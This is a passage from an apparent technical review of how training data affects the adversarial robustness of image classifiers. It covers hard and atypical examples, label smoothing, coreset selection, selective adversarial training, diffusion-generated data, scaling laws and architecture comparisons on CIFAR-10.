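Five seeds per set may be too few to detect a small difference in robust accuracy. If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a comparison with five seeds per set will often miss a difference smaller than 2 points. With ten seeds per set, it will often miss a difference smaller than about 1.3 points. Jing and colleagues used five seeds, which was enough to detect a gap of 4 points in clean accuracy.

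Both attacks are necessary because they usually, but not always, rank networks similarly. *Adversarial alignment* (2023) compared the tolerance of 100 networks to L2 PGD and C&W, using 100 images, and found a rank correlation of 0.71. PGD should run at several budgets, with very small ones for the standard networks, because at 8/255 nearly all of them would have zero accuracy and the training sets would look equally bad. C&W still gives useful distances for such networks. Running AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks would guard against differences caused by a failed attack.

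A difference in clean accuracy could distort the comparison, so robust accuracy should be reported with the share of initially correct images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Suppose the network trained on forgettable images falls from 80% to 40% accuracy under attack, and the one trained on memorable images falls from 76% to 40%. Their robust accuracy is the same, but the first keeps 50% of its correct answers and the second about 53%. C&W distances should likewise be measured on images that all the networks label correctly without an attack.

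With memorability scores for the test images, researchers could also compare robustness on memorable and forgettable ones. If training on memorable images improved robustness only on memorable test images, the cause might simply be that the training and test images were similar. An improvement on forgettable test images as well would be much better evidence that a network learns something from memorable images that protects it against attack.

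## Atypical and hard examples in the training set

The link between human memorability and adversarial robustness is only inferred, but researchers have directly tested how memorisation by networks affects robustness. They found that adversarial training gains little robustness from the hardest training images and that removing some of them can help slightly. Other researchers speed up adversarial training by attacking mainly the images that a network finds difficult. This is compatible with removing some of the hardest images, because choosing which images to train on is a separate decision from choosing which of them to attack.

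### The memorisation score

The memorisation score of a training image is the difference between two probabilities:

score = P(correct label, trained with the image) − P(correct label, trained without it)

Each probability is an average over many training runs. Suppose 100 networks train on a dataset that includes an image of an odd-looking plate, and 98 of them label it "plate". Another 100 train on the same dataset without that image, and 20 label it correctly. The score is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. For an ordinary white plate, the counts might be 100 and 99, giving a score of 0.01, because the networks can learn to recognize it from the other plates in the dataset.

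A high score usually marks an atypical example, but it can also mark a wrong label. If a photograph of a plate is labelled "apple", 95 of 100 networks trained on the image might give that label, compared with 1 of 100 trained without it, so the score is 0.94. A low score does not always mean that an image is easy, because an image that networks get wrong with or without training on it also scores close to zero.

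*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* applies the score to CIFAR-100. About 40% of the training images score above 0.15, and the researchers call these atypical. Typical images score below 0.02. A test image counts as atypical if removing a single atypical training image lowers the model's accuracy on it by more than 0.15. The two images usually look alike.

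### What networks learn from atypical images

After 200 epochs of PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 and a larger Wide ResNet had fitted nearly all the atypical training images. Under attack, the ResNet-18 still labelled about 80% of these images correctly, and the Wide ResNet about 100%. On atypical test images, clean accuracy rose slowly to about 40% during training, while robust accuracy stayed near 10%.

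Their explanation follows Schmidt and colleagues' result that robustness needs more data than clean accuracy does. An unusual kind of plate may appear only once or twice in the training set. That can be enough for a model to recognise a similar plate, but not when the image is under attack.

Low clean accuracy explains only part of the shortfall in robust accuracy on atypical test images. About a quarter of the networks' correct answers on these images stayed correct under attack. For a ResNet-18 trained on both typical and atypical images, about half of the correct answers on typical test images did, with 85% clean accuracy and 44% robust accuracy.

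That ResNet-18 comes from a second experiment, which tested whether atypical images also affect performance on typical ones. Every network trained on the typical images plus none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. Without atypical images, the ResNet-18 reached 92% clean and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images, 7 and 8 points more than with all of them. Under standard training, adding atypical images did no such harm.

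The comparison leaves out atypical test images, and a network trained only on typical images would probably lose clean accuracy on them. The comparison therefore does not show that removing atypical training images improves robust accuracy across the whole test set.

The researchers suspect that the harmful images are those that resemble another class. One plate image in CIFAR-100, for example, looks much like an apple, and a network that memorises it as a plate may confuse the two classes. As evidence, they report that the average cosine distance between ResNet-18's representations of typical images from different classes fell from 0.66 to 0.59 when they added the atypical images to the training set. But the formula they print is for cosine similarity, which rises as representations become more alike, so if they used it, the drop means that the classes moved apart.

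Benign Adversarial Training is designed to avoid fitting harmful atypical images while still fitting useful ones. Its reported clean accuracy is higher than that of PGD adversarial training, with comparable robustness.

### Random and wrong labels

A mislabelled image is a hard example whose label the rest of the dataset does not support, so a network can fit it only by memorising it. Memorising an unusual plate may help with similar plates in the test set, but memorising a wrong label has no such benefit. It can also make a network extremely fragile, as it did on Nakkiran's black and white images when the network fitted 10% wrong labels.

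Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, tested an extreme case by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. With the true labels, PGD adversarial training and TRADES both reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, with and without an attack. With random labels, PGD training failed to converge, while TRADES still reached nearly 100%. Changing the architecture, the number of attack steps, the optimiser or the perturbation budget did not make PGD training converge.

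The same Wide ResNet could fit the random labels under TRADES, so limited capacity did not explain its failure to fit them under PGD training. The TRADES loss includes a term for clean images, and during roughly the first 25 epochs the network began to memorise their labels while its accuracy on the attacked images did not rise. It fit the attacked images only later. PGD training has no such easier stage because it uses attacked images from the start.

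Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients. When the weights change slightly, the attack changes too, so the direction in which training should move the weights can change abruptly. They prove that this extra change is at most 2εK, where K limits how fast the gradient varies with the image. An upper limit does not show that large jumps happen, but they also measured abrupt changes near the starting weights. The best evidence is an experiment with a blended loss:

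loss = (1 − γ) · clean loss + γ · attacked loss

When they gradually raised γ from 0 to 1, PGD training converged on random labels.

As the share of random labels grew, the gap between training and test accuracy widened, until training no longer converged. Data augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips), weight decay and dropout often reduce overfitting, but they did not significantly limit how well TRADES memorised attacked images.

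Dong and colleagues argue that even correct labels can act like noise in adversarial training. If a dog image lies close to the boundary with cats, its attacked version may look ambiguous to the network, yet training still pushes the network towards full confidence in "dog". In their view, memorising such labels causes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while it keeps rising on training images. They reduced this overfitting by penalising overconfident predictions.

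### Why attacks make hard images harder

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures an image's difficulty by how often a network mislabels it during training. The paper begins with a linear classifier that turns an image's distance d from the decision boundary into a probability σ(d) for the correct class. The size of the loss gradient determines how much the image changes the weights, and it is roughly proportional to 1 − σ(d).

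Suppose an attack moves a hard image at d = 0.5 and an easy one at d = 4 towards the boundary by 1 each. Then 1 − σ(d) rises from 0.38 to 0.62 for the hard image and from 0.02 to 0.05 for the easy one. The attack therefore increases the hard image's influence on training about eight times as much as the easy one's.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. As the budget grew from 0 to 8/255, the average error on the 10,000 hardest training images rose a lot, while the error on the 10,000 easiest hardly changed. The timing of robust overfitting also suggests that hard images contribute to it. When Lee and colleagues reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epoch 100, the network began to fit the hard images under attack, and its robust accuracy on test images began to drop. Accuracy on the easy training images did not change.

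They also trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest images. With standard training, clean accuracy was almost the same, at 77.6% for the hardest and 78.5% for the easiest. With adversarial training at 8/255, the hardest images were almost useless on their own, giving 19.9% clean and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% for the easiest.

Another test left either the 5,000 easiest or the 5,000 hardest images out of the training set and measured robust accuracy on the omitted images. The network still labelled many of the easy images correctly under attack, but none of the hard ones. When the training set included the hard images, robust accuracy on them reached 100%. Part of this contrast follows from how Lee and colleagues chose the images. If a network often mislabels an image while training on it, it is unlikely to label that image correctly under attack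 without having trained on it.

### Removing hard images

Lee and colleagues tested whether fitting hard images helps by removing them and measuring performance on the normal test set. They used A3, a strong attack that adapts its starting points, at a budget of 8/255.

| Images removed from CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
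| 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the dataset raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Removing more than a fifth brought robust accuracy back down. The benefit was smaller at smaller perturbation budgets, and at 2/255, removing the hardest tenth slightly lowered robust accuracy.

A second experiment shows that the labels of the hardest images contribute little to robustness. Lee and colleagues either removed the 5,000 hardest images or gave them random labels.

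| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training | Clean, TRADES | Robust, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep correct labels | 86.8% | 46.1% | 84.8% | 46.7% |
| Give random labels | 82.3% | 45.7% | 82.1% | 46.2% |
| Remove | 86.0% | 48.8% | 84.7% | 48.8% |

Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered robust accuracy by only about half a point, so the correct labels had contributed very little to robustness. They had contributed more to clean accuracy, which fell by 4.5 points under PGD training.

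These gains of 2 to 3 points depend partly on when training stops. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, after robust overfitting has lowered it. In the earlier experiment, an unpruned network scored 51.8%, more than any network here. Robust accuracy peaks earlier in training, so stopping at the peak may raise it more than removing 5,000 images does. In the main comparison, which has the same 51.8% baseline, removing the hardest tenth gained only 0.8 points with PGD training and 0.6 with TRADES.

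Removing the hardest images also changes the class balance, because the hardest images in CIFAR-10 are mostly birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs. Under TRADES, robust accuracy was 54.1% with the full dataset and 54.6% when Lee and colleagues removed the hardest images regardless of class, but only 54.2% when they removed the hardest 500 from each class. Three other measures of difficulty gave similar results. Much of the small gain may therefore come from training on fewer images of the hard classes.

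The measured effect of removing hard images also depends on the attack. In the same experiment, removing the hardest tenth without balancing the classes lowered accuracy under PGD from 58.5% to 58.0%, but raised it under C&W from 56.5% to 57.4%. With PGD alone, the removal would have appeared slightly harmful.

Lee and colleagues also offer a proof that hard examples reduce robust accuracy. In their model, ordinary examples have one strong feature, while hard examples have a feature that looks strong in training but is weak on new data. The proof requires the classifier to add a non-zero constant to its score. If the constant is zero, a natural choice for two balanced classes, accuracy does not depend on the number of hard examples, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

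### Softening the labels instead

Because the right number of images to remove depends on the dataset and the budget, Lee and colleagues recommend keeping hard images but softening their labels. Ordinary label smoothing gives the correct class a probability below 1 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), gives the correct class of image i the probability

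1 − (1 − λ) · s_i

where s_i is the difficulty of the image, rescaled from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. With λ = 0.5, the easiest image keeps a probability of 1. An image with a difficulty of 0.2 gets 0.9. The hardest gets 0.5, and on CIFAR-10 each of the other nine classes gets about 0.056.

The next table gives robust accuracy under A3 at 8/255 after PGD adversarial training. STL-10 is a set of colour photographs in ten classes, with only 5,000 labelled training images.

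| Dataset | No change | Remove hardest 10% | Equal smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.8% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 28.1% | 27.7% | 29.3% |
| SVHN | 35.2% | 40.9% | 38.4% | 42.0% |
| STL-10 | 33.1% | 33.2% | 32.1% | 34.8% |

DPLS did best on every dataset and changed clean accuracy by less than a point. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness on both the easy and the hard classes rather than just shifting it between them. Equal smoothing of about the same average strength gained almost nothing on that dataset, which suggests that the gain comes from concentrating the smoothing on hard images.

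On SVHN, the choice of attack again made a large difference. DPLS appeared to raise robust accuracy from 52.9% to 76.5% under PGD, but its robust accuracy under A3 was only 42.0%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that misleading gradients seem to explain the gap.

### EasyCore

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, go much further and keep only the easiest images, between 5% and 60% of the dataset. Their method, EasyCore, is a way of choosing a coreset, a small subset meant to stand in for a full dataset. It measures difficulty by the average input-gradient norm (AIGN):

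AIGN(x) = (1/N) · sum over N epochs of ‖∇L(x, y)‖₂

The gradient here is with respect to the pixels, so its length shows how quickly a small change to the image can raise the loss. If the length is 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in four successive epochs, the AIGN is 0.35. An image at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 has an AIGN of 0.8 and counts as harder. EasyCore works as follows:

1. Train one network on the full dataset and save a copy after every epoch.
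2. Calculate the gradient length for every image with each copy, and average the results.
3. Sort the images by AIGN and keep the chosen fraction with the lowest values.
4. Train a new network on that fraction, with standard or adversarial training.

Ramesh and colleagues argue that the ranking of images changes little between networks, so one network can score them for others. They compared EasyCore with random subsets and several existing coreset methods. The networks in this table are ResNet-18s, and the attack is 20-step PGD.

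| Dataset and training | Share kept | EasyCore, clean | EasyCore, robust | Random, clean | Random, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 20% | 77.4% | 51.7% | 84.6% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 60% | 89.6% | 56.1% | 93.3% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 20% | 53.1% | 34.4% | 55.1% | 29.3% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 60% | 72.0% | 31.9% | 73.8% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 20% | 68.1% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 36.3% |
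| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 60% | 79.5% | 48.0% | 78.1% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 20% | 39.1% | 19.9% | 34.7% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 60% | 50.3% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 22.4% |

The reported gain of up to 7 points under standard training comes from CIFAR-100 with 60% of the images, where the best competing method reached 24.8%. The gain of up to 5 points under TRADES comes from CIFAR-100 with 20% of the images. EasyCore sometimes did worse than a random subset. With standard training on 20% of CIFAR-10, it had lower clean and robust accuracy. With TRADES on 40% of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 51.7% robust accuracy, compared with 52.8% for a random subset.

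The attack budget was the usual 8/255 for TRADES but only 8/2550, a tenth of that, for standard training. The smaller budget is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel value, so an ordinary image file could not store such a perturbation. The 56.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore almost no evidence about robustness to attacks of the usual size.

None of the tables includes a network trained on the full dataset. Ramesh and colleagues include one in a chart of CIFAR-10 accuracy after standard training, with images sorted by AIGN. Training on the 60% of images chosen by EasyCore gives higher robust accuracy on the easier images than training on the full dataset, but they give no average over all test images.

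The subset may well beat the full dataset at this tiny budget, but perhaps because it is smaller rather than because of which images it contains. Networks trained on random subsets of CIFAR-100 also became less robust as the subsets grew, falling from 29.3% with 20% of the images to 24.5% with 60%. All the networks trained for 300 epochs, so those with fewer images also received fewer weight updates.

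With TRADES, robust accuracy rose from 44.5% when training on 40% of CIFAR-10 to 48.0% on 60%, the largest subset. Training on the full dataset would therefore probably raise it further, and Zhang and colleagues reported 50.6% with the full dataset in a similar test.

EasyCore's advantage over random subsets could also depend on class balance, as Lee and colleagues found for the gains from removing hard images. Ramesh and colleagues balanced the classes on ImageNet but describe no balancing on the CIFAR datasets, where they found the largest gains under TRADES. They also tested only one attack, PGD. EasyCore looks useful for someone who must train on fewer images, but these results do not show that removing 40% or more of a dataset improves adversarial training.

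### Attacking only some of the images

To save time, selective adversarial training keeps the whole dataset but attacks only part of it, and uses the remaining images unaltered.

Gupta and Narayan tested an early version in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023). Every four epochs, they added random noise and a few grid lines to each training image and picked the images whose predicted class changed, about 30–40% of the dataset. One training step in three used attacked versions of these images, and the rest were ordinary training on the whole dataset. With FGSM as the training attack on CIFAR-10, this cut training time from 49.7 to 25.1 hours, while robust accuracy at 4/255 fell only from 86.1% to 85.5%. Both accuracies are suspiciously high, since Lee and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 72.6% under PGD at 4/255. Gupta and Narayan do not name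 their test attack, and a weak one could hide a larger loss in robustness.

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, choose images by their margin, the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. From each batch they draw a quarter of the images at random, with probabilities proportional to

1 / ( |margin| + a small constant )

Four images with margins of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 have probabilities of about 53%, 27%, 13% and 7% of being chosen in a single draw. Images close to the decision boundary are therefore the most likely to be attacked. The loss combines the attacked images with unaltered versions of the whole batch.

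| Images attacked in CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| A random quarter | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| A quarter chosen by margin | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| A quarter chosen by gradient matching | 73.5% | 32.2% |
| All | 78.7% | 38.0% |

Gradient matching, which selects images whose effect on the weights points in the same direction as the batch average, did little better than random choice. The margin rule did slightly better than attacking every image. But 38.0% is low for full adversarial training, and 11.6% is surprisingly high for a network trained without any, given that Crawford and colleagues' standard network had 0.7% robust accuracy at 8/255. Ye and colleagues mention AutoAttack in their set-up but report only PGD results.

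Training time also fell only modestly, from 256 to 199 minutes (22%). Ten-step PGD needs about ten extra passes through the network for each attacked image, so attacking only a quarter of the images should remove about two-thirds of the work.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, object that a margin describes the network only at the image itself. An image can have a large margin and still lie next to a region where the network's output changes sharply. They therefore compare each image x with an altered version x′, made by flipping, shifting, reshaping or partly erasing it:

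stability score = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ( ‖x − x′‖ + a small constant )

Here f gives the logits. A high score means an unstable output, and the procedure attacks the highest-scoring images in each batch. Asante and colleagues report robust accuracy comparable to or higher than other methods achieve, while attacking only 20–30% of each batch.

The score provably never exceeds the steepest change in the network's output near x, provided that x′ lies within the neighbourhood under study. But a flipped or shifted photograph usually lies far outside a budget of 8/255, so the proof does not show that the score measures stability at the scale of an attack. The score may still pick useful images.

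### Choosing what to train on and what to attack

A simplified training loss makes the two decisions visible:

loss = sum over i of keep_i · [ (1 − attack_i) · L(x_i) + attack_i · max L(x_i + δ) ]

keep_i and attack_i are each 0 or 1. Pruning and EasyCore set keep_i for each image. Selective adversarial training sets keep_i to 1 for every image and varies attack_i.

| Method | Images in training | Images attacked |
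|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial training | All | All |
| Pruning | All but the hardest 10–20% | All that remain |
| EasyCore with TRADES | Easiest 5–60% | All that remain |
| DPLS | All, with softer labels for hard images | All |
| Selection by margin | All | A quarter, mostly near the boundary |
| Selection by stability | All | The 20–30% with the least stable outputs |

The experiments also control for different things. When Ye and colleagues compared margin-based with random selection, they trained both networks on the same images and attacked the same number of images for each, so the 10-point difference in robust accuracy must come from which images they attacked. Lee and colleagues attacked every image they kept, so the effects of pruning come from changing the training set.

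An easy image may be useful in training even if attacking it adds little. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 easiest images from CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 2 points. But Ye and colleagues rarely attacked images with large margins and saw no loss.

Images near the boundary are also not necessarily the hardest. Consider a typical plate with a margin of 6, an ambiguous one with a margin of 0.5, and one that the network confidently calls an apple, with a margin of −6. Ye and colleagues' rule ignores the sign of the margin, so it would pick the ambiguous plate 86% of the time and each of the others 7% of the time. It would rarely attack the apple-like plate, which pruning would remove first. This may change late in training, when the network has memorised the apple-like plate and the plate's margin has become small and positive.

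A rule that attacks the images with the highest loss would instead start with the apple-like plate. With two classes, its loss would be about 6, compared with 0.002 and 0.47 for the other two plates. If that plate's label were wrong, most of the effort would go to the image from which the network learns least. Removing the hardest images before choosing which to attack could prevent this, but none of these studies tests the combination.

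## Dataset changes compared with adversarial training and with architecture

Removing hard images or softening their labels raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks by at most 2 or 3 percentage points, while adding images has raised it by 9 points or more. CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 is the best setting for comparing such gains with those from new architectures, because most researchers report results for it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models in this setting by accuracy under AutoAttack.

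*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 adversarially trained models on this leaderboard, which average 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust model has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. The paper dates from July 2026, but its newest models date from 2024. It omits at least one strong later network, a 2025 vision transformer (described below) that reached 95.8% clean accuracy, while no model in the paper exceeds 95.2%.

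Bunzel also compared each model's clean accuracy with that of a standard-trained network with the same or a similar architecture. The adversarially trained models were 7.6 points less accurate on average, and 7.9 points less accurate in the 41 cases where the architectures matched exactly.

### Adding real images, then generated ones

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues achieved one of the first large gains in robustness. They collected extra unlabeled images, labeled them with a standard classifier, and used them in adversarial training. Their network, a WRN-28-10 (a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels), reached 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, according to RobustBench rows copied in *Initial Query*.

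In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained ten networks of this architecture without extra images. The networks averaged 54.4% robust accuracy. The 5-point difference is only a rough estimate of what Carmon's extra images added, because the training methods also differed. The paper also cites a closer comparison for a larger network, WRN-70-16, in which extra real images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

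Such extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that its owners later withdrew because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal and colleagues found a way to do without it:

1. Train a generative model and a standard classifier on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.
2. Draw new images from the generative model and let the classifier label them.
3. Train a network adversarially on a mixture of original and generated images.

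Their best generator was DDPM, an early diffusion model. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack combined with a further attack.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 only | With 1 million generated images | With 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.64% | | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 66.10% |

Adding 100 million generated images without changing the architecture gained between 7.9 and 9.0 points. Replacing ResNet-18 with WRN-70-16 gained 6.5 points without generated images and 7.6 with them. A ResNet-18 with generated images was more robust than a WRN-70-16 without them. The networks in the last column trained five times as long as those in the middle column, so their results reflect both more images and more training. But the first million images had already added more than 6 points.

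*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model, to generate training images and kept almost the same training procedure. The robust accuracy of WRN-70-16 rose from 66.11% to 70.69%, and its clean accuracy from 88.74% to 93.25%. Both networks trained for 2,000 epochs with the same batch size, and the EDM network used half as many generated images. Better images probably account for most of this gain. Better labels may explain some of it, since this version of EDM generates each image for a chosen class and no classifier has to predict the label.

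For their smaller runs, which used 1 million images, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million and kept the 20% of each class that a standard classifier scored highest. The gains from these runs are harder to interpret because they reflect both a better generator and this selection.

Generated images also reduce the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. Bunzel estimates, from a related architecture, that a WRN-70-16 has a clean accuracy of about 95.3% after standard training. Its clean accuracy was 10 points lower than that after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone, but only 2 points lower with 50 million EDM images.

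### Why generated images help

The generator learns only from the original training set, so its images cannot add new facts about the classes. Their benefit suggests that adversarial training uses the original images poorly, as the gains from dropout also did. Gowal and colleagues give three conditions under which a network with unlimited capacity could learn as much from generated images as from the true distribution:

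- The classifier that supplies the labels is right about every realistic image.
- The generator never produces an image that is adversarial to this classifier.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

These conditions do not require most of the generated images to look real. To test this, Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the images of each class and sampled a million very blurry images from it. When these made up 20% of each batch, the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 rose by 0.93 points.

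Real networks have limited capacity, and they gain much more from better images. Gowal and colleagues used the features of a standard network to find each generated sample's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other samples from the same generator. For an ideal generator, the nearest neighbour would come from each of these three sets a third of the time. They also report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so a lower score is better.

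| Source of images | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to its own samples | FID | Robust accuracy, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 7.7 | |
| Normal distribution | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 117.6 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 26.4 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 13.8 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 2.6 | 58.17% |
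| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 3.2 | 60.73% |

Mixup blends pairs of training images. The blended images stay so close to the originals that they add little variety, which may explain why mixup has not helped adversarial training. StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID than DDPM, but its images gave 2.6 points less robust accuracy, so a low FID is not enough by itself. Gowal and colleagues think DDPM did better because it covered the range of real images more evenly, although five generators are too few to establish this.

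Accurate labels also help, but they need not be perfect. WRN-28-10 reached 60.73% robust accuracy when the classifier that labelled the generated images had 95.7% clean accuracy, and 58.15% when that classifier had only 74.5%. Without generated images, it reached 54.4%.

Adversarial training also produces altered images, which it normally discards after each epoch. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) keep them as extra training data. They add a term to the TRADES loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on its attacked versions from earlier epochs. An earlier attacked image gets more weight when the network assigns its correct class a low probability. The researchers report higher accuracy on clean images than existing methods, and strong robustness. Generating the images takes no extra computation, but the network still has to process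 them again.

### Scaling laws for model size, data and image quality

By 2023, the best networks used tens of millions of generated images, and it was unclear whether still more would solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and its training data. One of them can be written as

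loss = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^ε

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the number of images grows. The third is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of a given quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the constants from Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, each trained on between 5 million and 100 million images. They used three generators at various settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.5.

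The fitted minimum loss is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images, which have an FID of zero. Better generators would therefore reduce the loss even after adding more images stopped helping, but most of the minimum loss would remain.

Image quality also affects how best to divide computing power between network size and number of images. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so 100 times as much compute is best used on a network with about 9 times as many parameters and about 11 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit gives a network 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images.

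By these formulas, Wang and colleagues' best network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times images, the smaller network must have processed about 340 million images, compared with 100 million for the larger one. With more compute, a WRN-94-16 trained on 500 million samples reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

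These laws do not fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. In the runs used to fit them, each network trained on nearly every image only once, so doubling the number of images also doubled the amount of training. Repeating some runs with fewer images but the same number of training steps would show how much of the benefit comes from new images.

The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data. Reaching the level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for humans would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors. Their largest run used a little over 10^21, so the prediction extends about a billion times beyond the measurements. A second formula gives a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the accuracy limit somewhat. The prediction assumes Wide ResNets and TRADES, so a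 different method could have a different limit.

### Attacked images that people misclassify

Part of the predicted limit may come from the attacks themselves. Under AutoAttack, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 images and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

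This is the basis for the claim that about 10% of attacked test images no longer show their labelled class. That figure slightly overstates the attack's effect. The same people were about 25 points more accurate on the unaltered versions, so they also got roughly one in nine of those wrong. About 3 of the 9.5 points of human error therefore come from images that people misread without any attack.

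Bartoldson and colleagues also made a stricter count, in which an attacked image was valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They found 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. The others showed no clear object. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

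This is compatible with the measurements of Yang and colleagues, who found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, nearly seven times the budget of 8/255. They compared only images in the dataset, but an attacker can create new ones, such as a blurred horse that looks like a deer. Images 32 pixels wide contain so little detail that a small change can sometimes be enough to make one class look like another.

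The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks fool people more often when the attacked network is robust. A faint pattern that means nothing to a person can fool a fragile network, whereas a robust network may be fooled only when the visible object changes. The 7.3% is therefore an estimate for one very robust network, based on the answers of only four raters, GPT-4 and three members of the research team.

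### Changes of architecture on the same data

A network's architecture can affect its robustness apart from its size. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues (2021) varied the width and depth of adversarially trained networks and found that more parameters do not always improve robustness, and that shrinking the last group of layers can improve it.

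*Robust Principles* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) redesigned the Wide ResNet, including its depth, width and basic blocks. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, this raised Wang and colleagues' robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.07%, a gain of about 0.4 points. EDM images had raised the same architecture's robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

A larger change is to replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained transformers on the 50 million EDM images from the earlier study. After 2,000 epochs, their ViT-B/2 reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for WRN-70-16, and needed 56% as much computation per image.

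The gain of 0.6 points is partly due to different settings. Wu and colleagues trained ViT-B/2 with a lower weight for robustness in the TRADES loss and stronger label smoothing. With the same values as WRN-70-16, ViT-B/2 reached 71.07%, which reduces the gain to 0.4 points. The optimiser, the method for updating the network's parameters, also differed, but it is unlikely to explain the rest, because training a WRN-28-10 with the transformer's optimiser raised its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

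Their headline result, 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy, is due more to training time. It comes from training ViT-L/2, a larger transformer, for 10,000 epochs. The same architecture reached 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs. Judging by the reported speeds, the 10,000-epoch run took about 16 times as much computing time as the 2,000-epoch run of ViT-B/2.

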